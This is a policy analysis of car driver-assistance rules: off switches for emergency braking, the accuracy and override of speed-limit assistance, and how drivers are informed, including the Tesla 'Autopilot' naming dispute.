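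The same data are compatible with a much higher figure. The cars averaged about 400 trips each. If the 60 cars drove every trip with emergency braking off, and each of the others drove ten trips that way, the total would be about 323,000 trips, or 2.7 per cent. The true share is probably much lower, because not every owner is likely to have used the switch. But unless Volkswagen counted the trips directly, the share could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 2.7 per cent.

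The summary also omits where and why drivers switched the system off. Doing so on six hundred trips would lose hardly any of the safety benefit if the trips were on race tracks, but could lose much more if they were through city centres at night. Because the cars had the UN type of switch, the data can't show how drivers would use a switch that takes a single press and keeps the system off after a restart.

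NHTSA rejected the data because roads and driving habits in the United States differ from those in Europe, and the petitioners had not shown that European drivers were representative. This objection is fair, but NHTSA did not offer American figures. It could have made the stronger objection that the European cars only had to meet the UN limits, which allow later braking than FMVSS 127 does. If the American standard leads to more false activations, as the carmakers predict, American drivers will have more reason to use a switch than the Europeans in Volkswagen's data.

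### How often drivers switch systems off

In a 2018 American study by Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS, observers checked the settings of 983 vehicles that owners had brought to dealers for service. Front crash prevention, which includes both collision warnings and automatic braking, was on in 93 per cent of the vehicles that had it. Lane departure warning and lane keeping were on in only 51 per cent. In an earlier IIHS study of 184 Hondas, the collision warning was on in all but one car, and the lane departure warning was on in about a third.

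These checks show how a car was set on one day, so they can't be compared directly with Volkswagen's count of repeated deactivations. Still, 7 per cent is far higher than Volkswagen's 0.005 per cent, probably because many American cars of that period kept the driver's setting after a restart. A driver who switched the system off once, perhaps after a false activation, could then drive without it for years. With a UN switch, the driver would have to repeat the procedure before every trip, and most people would probably stop doing it.

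The difference between braking and lane keeping also fits drivers' experience. Emergency braking may go years without activating, whereas a lane warning can sound several times a day, for instance when a driver moves over for a cyclist without indicating. How often a system interrupts ordinary driving may therefore matter more than how forcefully it does so. The EU's requirement for a separate way to silence the warnings helps because a driver tired of the noise can stop it and keep the steering correction.

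Satisfaction surveys are less informative. NADA, the US car dealers' association, argued for a switch by telling NHTSA that only 59 per cent of people in a Consumer Reports survey were satisfied with their emergency braking. NHTSA answered that the systems had been on sale for many years, so it had no reason to expect a problem with acceptance. The 93 per cent in the IIHS study supports NHTSA, since many drivers who are not satisfied with the system evidently leave it on.

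### How many lives a switch could cost

The simplest way to estimate how many deaths an off switch would cause is to start from the 362 lives a year that NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save, and to assume that the benefit is proportional to use. If drivers switch emergency braking off on 1 per cent of trips, 1 per cent of the benefit is lost. At Volkswagen's 0.005 per cent, that is about 0.02 lives a year, or one death every 55 years. At 5 per cent, it is 18 deaths a year.

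The last column of this table shows the figures if trips with emergency braking off are ten times as likely to need it as other trips, instead of equally likely.

| Share of trips with emergency braking off | Basis | Deaths a year, equal risk | Deaths a year, tenfold risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | The petitioners' figure | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2.7% | Highest share compatible with the 0.2% of cars | 10 | 79 |
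| 5% | Assumed | 18 | 125 |
| 7% | Vehicles with the system off in the IIHS study | 25 | 155 |

The deaths rise by less than a factor of ten in the lower rows, because the total benefit stays at 362 lives and the riskier trips already account for a large part of it.

A switch could also prevent deaths, for example by avoiding a false activation in front of a truck. If the risk is equal on all trips, each death prevented per year offsets the deaths caused by switching the system off on about 0.28 per cent of trips. If drivers switched it off on 0.005 per cent of trips, the petitioners' figure, the switch would have to prevent only one death in 55 years to break even, which it could easily do. At 5 per cent it would have to prevent 18 a year, and nobody has shown that false activations kill that many people in the United States. Without a measured rate of false activations, the number of deaths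 a switch would prevent is a guess.

Switching off emergency braking on 5 per cent of trips would also lose benefits worth about as much as the whole standard costs. Boursorama reports that NHTSA puts the standard's costs at 354 million dollars a year and its net benefits at 5.82 to 7.26 billion dollars over the vehicles' lifetimes. Adding the costs back gives a gross benefit of 6.17 to 7.61 billion dollars, and 5 per cent of that is 309 to 381 million dollars.

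The figure of 362 lives underestimates the benefit lost when drivers switch off emergency braking. NHTSA calculated it as the improvement over the average car it had tested. Those cars already had emergency braking, so the figure leaves out the benefit that existing systems provide.

The number of people who die in the relevant crashes limits how many deaths switching off emergency braking could cause. According to NHTSA, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in 2019. In the same year 6,272 pedestrians died in traffic, and about 65 per cent of pedestrians who are killed are struck by the front of a light vehicle. Together, these crashes account for roughly 5,900 deaths. If emergency braking could prevent all of them, switching it off on 0.005 per cent of trips would lead to 0.3 more deaths a year under the same proportional assumption, and switching it off on 5 per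 cent would lead to about 290.

The result depends far more on how often drivers switch the system off than on the system's exact benefit. It also depends on which drivers switch it off. Those who follow closely and brake late will get more warnings and unwanted interventions, so they have more reason to switch it off, but they are also more likely to need it. This would make the proportional estimate too low. Switching off for a car wash or a race track would make it too high, because those trips account for almost none of the 362 lives.

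Counting trips can also mislead, since an 800 km holiday drive counts the same as a drive to the shops. Drivers may also behave differently with the system off. Some will pay more attention, while others will forget that they switched it off, though only for one trip, because the system turns back on automatically at the next start.

### Whether responsibility requires a switch

The Automotive Safety Council told NHTSA that drivers should be able to turn off emergency braking because it assists them while they keep primary responsibility for driving. NHTSA disagreed that emergency braking is an "assist function" and added that even if it were, this would not justify an off switch.

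It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they cannot control, but a switch is only one form of control, and the Vienna Convention accepts an override instead. An override that works in time lets the driver correct a mistake by the car and still have its help in the next emergency.

When false braking ends too soon for the driver to override it, the case for an off switch is strongest if the driver can predict the braking, for example because it recurs at a bridge on the way to work. A driver who has never experienced false braking gains much less control from a switch, because they don't know when to use it.

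Making manufacturers pay for crashes caused by false activations could also restore fairness, because a ban on the off switch would then no longer leave drivers liable for braking they could not prevent. At present some drivers bear the cost, like the French Ford owner whose insurer held her responsible. A country that bans the switch has a stronger duty to make sure investigators can find out whether the driver or the car applied the brakes.

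### People outside the car

Much of the benefit of emergency braking goes to pedestrians and people in the vehicle ahead, who have no say in whether the driver switches it off. This makes a ban on switching it off harder to criticise as paternalism than it would be if the system protected only the driver. NHTSA argued similarly that it could not leave pedestrian braking to the market, because buyers may be less willing to pay for a system that protects someone else.

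The same reasoning applies to false activations, which endanger people in the car behind who did not choose that risk either. A driver whose car repeatedly brakes hard on a clear motorway may protect others by switching the system off until a workshop has repaired it. Protecting people outside the car is therefore a reason to ban switching off only if the ban leads to fewer serious crashes. In most cars, leaving emergency braking on reduces serious crashes.

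The objection that a ban on switching off is paternalistic is stronger for lane keeping than for emergency braking, because when a car leaves the road and hits a tree, the people hurt are usually inside it. But a car can also drift into oncoming traffic or towards a cyclist, so switching off lane keeping can endanger others too. Requiring drivers to repeat a short procedure before each trip to switch it off is a reasonable compromise, since it leaves the decision with them but makes switching off by habit tedious.

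Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed any off switch but suggested similar safeguards in case NHTSA allowed one. Drivers would have to complete several steps with the vehicle stationary, a warning lamp would stay on, and the car would record the deactivation. These conditions are stricter than the UN ones, which allow deactivation at up to 10 km/h.

### False alarms and the incentive to fix them

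Regulation No. 152 acknowledges that false warnings and false braking can encourage drivers to switch off the emergency braking system. Drivers who do so lose its protection in real emergencies. Banning drivers from switching it off prevents this loss but does not stop the false activations.

Honda and NADA told NHTSA that without a switch there could be substantially more false activations. Some cars would brake falsely on trips when the driver would otherwise have turned the system off, but the software would make no more mistakes per kilometre than before. NHTSA was not persuaded and replied that manufacturers should solve the engineering problem. That reply has some merit, because a manufacturer that can tell annoyed customers to use the switch is under less pressure to improve the software.

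An off switch can also help manufacturers find faults. If drivers of one model switch off emergency braking much more often than drivers of similar cars, or start doing so after an update, the manufacturer has a good reason to look for false activations. Switch data is more complete than complaints because a connected car can report every use of the switch. Manufacturers would lose this data if off switches were banned, although they could still log how often drivers override the brakes.

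### Ways around a missing switch

The Alliance warned that in some cars, drivers who want emergency braking off would have to switch off stability control, losing protection against skidding as well. NHTSA answered that manufacturers decide whether switching off stability control also switches off emergency braking, and whether to offer a stability control switch at all. It also noted that emergency braking comes back on at the next start. That limits how long the problem lasts, but on that one trip the driver would be safer with a switch for emergency braking alone.

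A driver can also turn off emergency braking by selecting tow mode without a trailer. The standard restricts controls according to their purpose and sets no minimum number of steps for modes that turn emergency braking off as a side effect. An American driver might therefore need only one press, while a European driver needs two deliberate actions. Manufacturers can prevent this by having the car check for a trailer first, which NHTSA already expects them to do.

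Owners may also cover a sensor or pull a fuse. Both are worse than using a switch, because they may disable other systems that use the same sensor or circuit, and the car won't turn emergency braking back on at the next start. Nobody has counted how many drivers would do this, so these workarounds do not show that a ban would fail, but NHTSA cannot assume that emergency braking will be on for every trip once the switch is removed.

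NHTSA still has time to collect the American data it found missing from Volkswagen's petition. Until the standard applies, manufacturers can sell cars with a switch in the United States. Manufacturers of connected cars could report how many trips drivers make with emergency braking off, on what kinds of road, and whether it stays off after a restart. With these figures and the data on false activations it has already requested, NHTSA could compare the deaths a switch might cause with those it might prevent.

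## Speed-limit assistance: errors, override and switching off

Drivers can check speed-limit assistance more easily than emergency braking, because the car displays the limit it has detected and the correct one is usually on a roadside sign. Drivers therefore notice the system's mistakes. They can also switch it off more easily than emergency braking.

Every newly registered car and van in the EU has needed speed-limit assistance since July 2024, according to auto motor und sport's *Kommt eine automatische Tempo-Bremse per Satellit?*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* sets out the technical rules.

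### How the car finds the limit

Software can read speed-limit signs in the camera image and keep each limit until another sign changes or ends it. It can also use the car's satellite position to work out which road the car is on and look up the limit in a map.

Many cars determine the speed limit both by reading signs and by using a map, so the software needs a rule for when the two disagree. At roadworks, a newly read sign should normally take priority over the map. After a turn into a side street, the map is the better source because the last sign applied to another road.

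Motorway exits cause errors with both cameras and maps. A 60 km/h sign on an exit is often visible from the main carriageway, and the software may apply it to a car that is staying on the motorway. A map avoids this error, but a satellite position that is a few metres off can place the car on the exit or on a parallel road. In *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, fleets that had mostly installed add-on devices reported the most trouble where the limit changes, such as at on-ramps and roadworks.

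Many speed limits are not posted as numbers. In much of Europe, a town's name sign sets a limit of 50 km/h, so the software has to interpret the sign according to that country's rules. If the car joins a road between two signs, there is no sign for the camera to detect.

Maps fill these gaps only if they are up to date, as Machiani also stresses in a Californian study. Wales lowered its default limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph in September 2023, which made older maps wrong on thousands of streets at once. The European Commission requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the car's first seven years. After that they may charge a reasonable fee, but they must keep the system accurate for at least 14 years.

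Some limits depend on the weather, the time of day, the vehicle or the driver. On French motorways, the limit is normally 130 km/h but falls to 110 km/h in rain and for new drivers. EU law lets the system assume the most common case instead of taking such conditions into account. A car on a French motorway may therefore display 130 km/h in heavy rain and still comply.

If the system cannot determine the speed limit, it must signal this. It may display an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside it. The signal tells the driver to rely on the road signs instead, and few other assistance systems indicate when they are uncertain. The driver gets no such signal when the software reads the wrong sign without detecting the error.

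### What counts as accurate under EU law

The main approval test is a 400 km drive on public roads. The system must have the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance, and for at least 80 per cent of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, motorways and similar roads, and other non-urban roads. Each type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the distance must be driven in darkness. The tester may stop after 300 km if the result has become stable.

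A system can therefore be wrong on a fifth of the urban distance and still pass. If urban roads make up a quarter of the route, it needs 93.3 per cent accuracy on the rest of the route to reach 90 per cent overall.

A separate test checks whether the system recognises signs that are not in the car's map, so a car that relies only on its stored map will fail. The test uses at least three numerical speed-limit signs, and the correct limit must appear within two seconds of passing each one. The signs must be undamaged and unobstructed, and the weather must not affect their visibility.

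The authority, its technical service and the manufacturer agree on the route for the 400 km drive in advance. They are not allowed to choose an extreme route to produce a pass or a failure, but one route cannot represent every country in the EU. For countries it does not represent, the technical service relies on the manufacturer's documents. Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledges the same problem in its road test for trucks, which it does not intend as statistically significant evidence of accuracy across Europe.

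### Accuracy on real roads

Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation that works for insurers, drove three cars for a total of about 7,200 km. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports these results:

| Car | Correct limit, share of distance | Correct limit, share of limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | almost 98% | 82.6% |
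| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars were right for more than 90 per cent of the distance, the EU's threshold, but the MG was wrong at about one limit change in four. Auto Express's headline describes this as failing "25% of the time", which is misleading because the MG was wrong for only 8.7 per cent of the distance. If every error began at a limit change, the MG's average error covered about a third of the average distance between changes, and the BMW's about a sixth.

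Long stretches with an unchanged limit raise the score by distance, even though the system has little to do there. The share of limit changes it gets right is a better test, because that is when drivers most need the information. Thatcham therefore wants this measure added to the approval test. Its chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, suggests a minimum of 90 per cent, which only the BMW would have met.

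According to Al-Ani, the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph and the BMW's were much larger, a difference that a count of errors does not show. The Tesla also had trouble with LED signs and with country roads, where its map data was worse. The cars displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which is a legal limit on British public roads. Software could reject these by checking them against a list of permitted values, but that would not catch a 30 displayed in place of a 50.

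Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports Thatcham's claim that the three cars' systems are representative of 10 per cent of those in new cars. The sample is therefore too small to give an average for the market, but the results do show that cars meeting the EU threshold can differ widely in how often a driver will notice a mistake.

Euro NCAP's older ratings did not show this difference. Euro NCAP called speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating covers the i5. It had driven each car about 97 km on mixed roads and tested it on a track. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP is now introducing drives of around 1,900 km in at least three European countries.

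### Warnings and the accelerator

Manufacturers may choose how the car responds when the driver exceeds the limit:

| Type of feedback | When it starts | When it must end |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light and sound | Light within 1.5 s, sound usually after 3 to 6 s | Sound after at most 5 s |
| Flashing light and a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Light within 1.5 s, pedal usually after 3 to 6 s | Pedal feedback after at most 12 s |
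| Stiffer accelerator pedal alone | Within 1.5 s | After at most 20 s |
| Speed control | Within 1.5 s | When the driver overrides it |

The sound starts sooner the faster the car is going. At 30 per cent or more above the limit, a car at constant speed must sound the warning after three seconds. If a driver enters a 50 km/h zone at 80 km/h without slowing down, the system may take two seconds to determine the limit and another three to sound the warning, by which time the car has travelled 111 m. The system must not sound the warning if the driver releases the accelerator completely and the car slows down.

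Some annoying warnings occur even when the system has the correct limit, because it compares the limit with the speedometer reading, which may be too high but never too low. If the speedometer reads 3 km/h too high, the warning for a 50 km/h limit can start just above a true speed of 48 km/h. Manufacturers may reduce this effect by allowing a tolerance of up to 3 per cent.

Speed control reduces engine power, and in cars and vans may also brake at up to 3 m/s². If it wrongly applies a 60 km/h exit sign to a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car can slow by 16 km/h in the first 1.5 seconds of braking. This is much gentler than false emergency braking, but it can still surprise a driver close behind.

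The driver can override speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. The manufacturer may not require a kick-down for this, although the driver may choose that setting. After an override, speed control stays suspended until, for example, the car slows to the displayed limit, the driver fully releases the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the system detects a lower limit. A driver who has corrected the error on the motorway can therefore continue normally. This makes the override rule clearer and more useful than the one for emergency braking.

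When cruise control is on, the driver's foot is usually off the accelerator and cannot feel the pedal, so the car must instead either try to slow down or give a visible and audible warning. Auto Express notes that adaptive cruise control can brake or accelerate harshly if it follows an implausible displayed limit.

### Wrong warnings on a 50 km commute

A system that only just meets the EU's distance requirement has the wrong limit for 5 km of a 50 km drive. To estimate the number of wrong warnings, we also need to know how often the limit changes and whether the wrong limits are too high or too low.

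Suppose a driver makes 440 trips to work a year, the limit changes 20 times on each trip, and the driver always travels exactly at the correct limit. An error then causes a warning only if the displayed limit is too low. Suppose also that half the errors are too low and that each of these lasts long enough to trigger one warning.

| Accuracy at limit changes | Wrong limits per trip | Wrong warnings per trip | Wrong warnings per year |
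|---|---|---|---|
| 74.3% (MG ZS) | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1,130 |
| 82.6% (Tesla Model Y) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 770 |
| 90.3% (BMW i5) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 430 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 44 |

Even at Al-Ani's suggested minimum, this driver would get roughly one warning per trip, and every warning would be wrong because the driver never exceeds the limit. Someone who often speeds will also get many justified warnings, so the same system will seem more accurate to them.

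The other half of the errors give the driver no warning when one is needed. For example, if the system registers a limit of 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, it won't warn a driver travelling at 65 km/h. EU law does not require the car to show the limit unless it detects that the driver is exceeding the limit it has registered, so in some cars the driver may have no chance to notice the error.

Errors on a commute also tend to recur in the same places. An outdated map will give the wrong limit for the same street every morning, so one driver may never hear a wrong warning while another hears three on every trip. The second driver has a good reason to switch the system off, however accurate it is on average.

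### Switching off and shortcut buttons

The European Commission requires manufacturers to let drivers switch off either the whole system or just its warning or speed control. Manufacturers may also let drivers turn off the sound or pedal feedback while keeping the flashing light, or offer a button that ends a single warning. The system must come back on each time the driver starts the car, although manufacturers may have it do so only if the driver's door has been opened.

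Unlike the rules for emergency braking, those for speed-limit assistance set no minimum number of steps and no maximum speed for switching the system off. Manufacturers can therefore provide shortcuts. Renault and Dacia let drivers save their preferred assistance settings and apply them by pressing a button twice. In several recent Kia models, holding down the mute button on the steering wheel silences the speed warning.

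A shortcut for switching off speed-limit assistance makes it easy for drivers to do so out of habit at the start of every trip, which weakens the effect of having the system turn back on each time. But if the setting is deep in a touchscreen menu, some drivers will look for it while driving. At 50 km/h, a driver who searches for five seconds travels 69 m without watching the road. A shortcut that silences only the speed warning is safer than a menu search, and it can leave the speed limit on display.

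Al-Ani says drivers switch the system off because it is inaccurate, but doesn't say how many do. The Commission should have better data, because manufacturers have to report the share of driving time or distance with each type of feedback switched on, how often drivers exceed the detected limit, and how long they leave the system on. Approval authorities had to pass the combined figures to the Commission from July 2024, and then at least every six months for two years.

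These reports could show whether drivers tolerate a stiff pedal better than a sound. They contain no data on accuracy, so they cannot show whether drivers switched the system off because it made errors or because it correctly warned them too often. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the reports.

### Effects on speed and crashes

A system that limits speed can reduce speeding considerably. NYC DCAS (2024), the agency that manages New York City's vehicles, equipped about 500 of them with a device that prevents acceleration beyond a set margin over the limit. Among 270 vehicles analysed, the time spent more than 11 mph (18 km/h) over the limit fell by 64 per cent after activation. The fall was similar when measured against vehicles without the device, so a general change in traffic is unlikely to explain it. However, the drivers were using their employer's vehicles, so the result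 may not apply to private cars, and it provides little evidence about systems that only warn.

In British trials between 2004 and 2006, Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds gave 79 private and fleet drivers a car with a speed limiter they could override. Speeding decreased, but the drivers who stood to gain most in safety tended to override the limiter more. Average results can therefore overstate how much such a system does for the most dangerous drivers.

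Evidence on crashes is weaker. Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations* reports ETSC's claim that speed-limit assistance should reduce collisions by 30 per cent, which is an expectation rather than a count of crashes. In 2005 Carsten and Fergus Tate predicted that a compulsory limiter that used fixed speed limits and that drivers could not override would prevent 20 per cent of injury crashes. A sound that stops after five seconds is unlikely to achieve more than that.

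Survey answers also depend on whether the car only warns the driver or slows itself down. According to IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), more than 60 per cent of US drivers said in 2025 that they would accept visible and audible warnings, and about half would accept a car that slowed down by itself. Many of them had probably never driven with either, so their answers probably don't reflect experience of several wrong warnings in one trip. IIHS's draft test covers what the car displays, when it warns and which settings apply each time it starts.

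### Proposed changes in the EU

The General Safety Regulation makes speed-limit assistance compulsory, and the Commission has committed to evaluating the regulation in 2027 (ETSC, 2026). ETSC's *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026) lists better accuracy among its priorities for that review. Adding a count of limit changes to the approval test would be an obvious way to improve accuracy.

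In December 2025 the Commission proposed a category for electric cars up to 4.2 m long and said it would try to exempt them from new safety requirements for ten years. These cars would still need today's speed-limit assistance, but could avoid a stricter accuracy test until about 2036. ETSC opposes the exemption because they will mostly be driven in cities, where pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk.

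The same package would exempt electric vans between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from fixed 90 km/h speed limiters, as Ragonnaud and Wainstain (2026) explain for the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission expects no conflict with its road-safety policy, partly because modern vehicles have speed-limit assistance. That assistance is a poor substitute for a fixed limiter, since the driver can switch it off and it would allow 130 km/h wherever it identified that as the limit. ETSC adds that a heavy van is just as dangerous in a collision whether it is electric or not.

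In July 2026 several newspapers reported that the EU might require cars to limit their speed automatically, including The Leader in *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026). The original Mail on Sunday report relied on anonymous sources and described a limiter that drivers could override only briefly. A Commission spokesperson told the Telegraph that the talks were purely exploratory. The Commission later told auto motor und sport that it was not examining a version with compulsory speed limiting, which does not quite match the earlier statement. However, the magazine found no such proposal in public EU documents.

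### Stricter rules for combined assistance

UN Regulation No. 171 requires combined assistance to display the detected speed limit continuously, so the driver can notice if it is too high or too low. Noticing an error matters more here than with a system that only warns, because the error can change the car's speed without any action by the driver.

The regulation also prohibits a standing offset, such as a setting that keeps the car 10 km/h above every limit. UNECE distinguishes the maximum speed set by the driver from the current maximum, up to which the system controls the car. The driver can still go faster by pressing the accelerator, but has to decide to do so each time. With a standing offset, one decision at the start of a journey would apply to every limit along the way, including those near schools and in villages.

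### Compulsory limiters for convicted speeders

Some US states treat a speed limiter as an alternative to taking away a dangerous driver's licence. Virginia courts have been able to order one since July 2026, for instance after a conviction for driving at more than 100 mph (161 km/h). A 2025 Washington State law will require limiters from 2029 for certain drivers who lost their licence for speeding and want to drive again.

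These drivers are not allowed to switch the limiter off, because the order would then achieve little. In the British trials, the drivers who most needed the limiter were the most inclined to override it. Washington does allow up to three overrides a month.

Errors are harder to tolerate when the driver cannot switch the device off. If it still applies a 40 mph limit after the car has joined a 65 mph motorway, traffic travelling at the limit closes on the car from behind at 25 mph (40 km/h). A margin above the limit, like New York's, reduces this difference but does not remove it. Three overrides may be enough for emergencies, but a driver who meets the error on the way to work each day will use them up within a week.

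Most businesses in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* said such errors took between 15 minutes and 24 hours to correct. Some had added a margin or a temporary override. A convicted driver has no fleet manager to call the supplier, so a court that orders a limiter should make sure the driver can report a wrong limit and have it corrected just as quickly.

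## What drivers are told before and while they drive

Drivers cannot check emergency braking or steering assistance against a roadside sign, so they depend more on the manual, the advertising and the symbols on the dashboard. UN Regulation No. 171 has rules on all three for combined assistance, but those rules do not cover some facts a driver needs to supervise the system.

### What the driver gets and what the authority gets

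Besides the user manual, the manufacturer must provide free information about combined assistance that a non-technical audience can understand. It may be a document, a video or a website. UNECE requires it to cover, among other things, the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities, limitations and boundaries, how to override the system and what each message means. The manufacturer must not mislead customers about what the system can do or its level of automation. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for encouraging drivers to read the material, such as a regular reminder when they switch the system on.

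The approval authority gets much more precise information than drivers do. The manufacturer lists every input the system senses and describes how each affects the car's behaviour. It declares the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle, on a straight road and in a bend. It also declares the distance at which the system can respond to a motorcycle behind the car, and whether it can respond to toll stations, railway crossings and lanes that end.

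Manufacturers don't have to include any of these figures in the driver's material. They can probably meet the requirement with a general warning that the system may not react to stationary vehicles at high speed. A driver who knew that the declared limit was 80 km/h would have a much better idea of when to brake.

A system may fail even at its declared speed, because it only has to succeed in 90 per cent of the corresponding tests. The authority runs each basic test at least twice, repeats it once if one run fails, and requires two successes. A system that succeeded in only 70 per cent of runs would still pass such a test 78 per cent of the time, so the manufacturer's evidence that the system meets the 90 per cent requirement matters a great deal.

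The most serious omission is that UNECE does not require the driver's material to indicate which system boundaries the car can detect. The material must describe the boundaries, and the manufacturer must justify to the authority any that the car cannot detect. For example, if a manual lists heavy rain and worn lane markings but the car detects only the rain, a driver who has seen the car give a warning in rain may wrongly expect one where the markings are worn.

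One extra column of a table in the manual would be enough to list the conditions the car fails to recognise. That list would reveal far less to a competitor or an attacker than the documents manufacturers have good reasons to keep confidential, such as their analysis of faults and cyber-attacks, which stays on their premises, where the authority can inspect it.

Better instructions may still not be enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise very reliable assistance on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the assistance did not respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders to supervise it. They had apparently given more weight to the system's half hour without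 a mistake than to the instructions.

### Names and advertising

Many people hear a system's name long before they see its manual. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave about 2,000 US drivers only the names of five systems and asked what they thought would be safe to do while using each one. For "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most a third for each of the other names.

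In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 42 per cent of those with Autopilot were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. The figure was 53 per cent among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, although that name had misled fewer people in the first survey. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so what a system allows may influence drivers' beliefs at least as much as its name.

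The best-known case about such names comes from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla began advertising "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in May 2021 with the claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both terms misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the names belong to "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

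The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend Tesla's licences.

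Tesla complied with the order but also sued to reverse it and restore its right to use both names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). In its filing of 13 February, Tesla argued that everyone who bought or used the features had first seen "clear and repeated statements" that the car could not drive itself. The DMV's finding stands unless the court overturns it.

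The dispute is about whether an accurate warning makes up for a misleading name. Tesla's argument is reasonable for an owner who reads the warnings before the first drive, but much weaker for someone who borrows the car or has only seen the advertising. The claim that the driver need do nothing directly contradicted the warnings. The IIHS surveys support the DMV on first impressions and suggest that many owners remain too confident after seeing the warnings.

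Such claims can be harder for buyers to challenge than for a regulator. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that, in a separate lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims, a federal appeals court ruled that buyers could not sue as a class because nothing proved they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the statement was true. The DMV's case concerned what Tesla had published and did not depend on what each buyer had read.

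Regulation No. 171 leaves the choice of names largely to national authorities. According to its introduction, manufacturers should not use marketing terms that these authorities have judged misleading. The binding ban on misleading descriptions covers the manufacturer's documentation, including educational material for consumers.

Three people died in March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in use. After the crash, China's industry ministry, MIIT, met carmakers on 16 April and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do. Reuters reported from a record of the meeting that carmakers could no longer use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements.

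In September 2025 MIIT also published a draft mandatory safety standard for combined assistance. It distinguishes assistance within a single lane, across several lanes and along a navigation route, and it includes requirements for monitoring the driver. The standard would apply to new vehicle types from 1 January 2027, but the draft is not binding, so manufacturers should check that date against the final version.

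The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, creates two marketing offences. One is using protected terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. The other is marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. In 2025 the government consulted on protecting terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless", and it aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

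The Act would stop a dealer from calling combined assistance "driverless". It would do little about a brochure that exaggerates how well the system handles roadworks, as long as the brochure makes clear that a human has to drive. Such a brochure would fall under general rules on misleading advertising.

### What the car shows while driving

Once the car is moving, UNECE requires combined assistance to inform the driver about its status and about certain events. The messages must be unambiguous and timely, and the most urgent must take priority. This table compares the main duties with details that UNECE does not specifically require:

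| Situation | What the car must show | What the rules do not specifically require |
|---|---|---|
| The system becomes active or goes into stand-by | The new status | The reason |
| The system proposes a lane change | The proposed manoeuvre | The reason |
| The system cancels a lane change | A visual signal with a sound or vibration | The reason |
| The car detects that it has reached a system boundary | A notice, or only the change of status | Which boundary it is |
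| The car detects a boundary ahead | A notice with "appropriate lead time" | A minimum number of seconds |
| The car detects a failure | At least a visual signal | The cause |

The driver therefore learns what the system is doing or about to do, but often not why. UNECE requires the system to have a "justifiable reason" before it proposes a manoeuvre, but the display does not have to show that reason. A driver asked to confirm a lane change may not know whether it is meant to overtake a truck or follow the navigation route, and so cannot easily judge whether it is worth making.

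The original text also specified at least three seconds' notice, where possible, before any manoeuvre the system starts by itself. At 130 km/h, a car travels 108 m in that time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later amendment removed references to such manoeuvres to prevent misinterpretation. For a car that starts its own lane changes, a tester should check the notice period in the later series of amendments under which the authority approved the car.

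The rules on following distance let a car or van either display the distance setting all the time or tell the driver, when the system first becomes active on a journey, that the setting is below two seconds. The second option saves space on the dashboard, but the driver may have forgotten the message an hour later.

Adding a reason to every message could keep drivers' eyes off the road for longer. Reading ten words at 250 words a minute takes 2.4 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 87 m. UNECE counts a look at the dashboard as a look away from the road, so reading a detailed explanation there can contribute to an attention warning. A symbol or a short spoken phrase is safer than a sentence on a screen.

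### The light that shows a malfunction

A warning light is more important for emergency braking than for combined assistance. Drivers notice quickly when combined assistance stops steering, but emergency braking hardly ever activates, so they would not notice that it had stopped working.

FMVSS 127 requires the car to detect malfunctions of emergency braking, including a loss of performance caused solely by a blocked sensor. A warning light must come on if a malfunction or the system's own adjustments reduce its performance below the standard's minimum.

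Carmakers asked for more specific terms and a test procedure. NHTSA refused in November 2024, saying the requirement already satisfied the law on safety standards.

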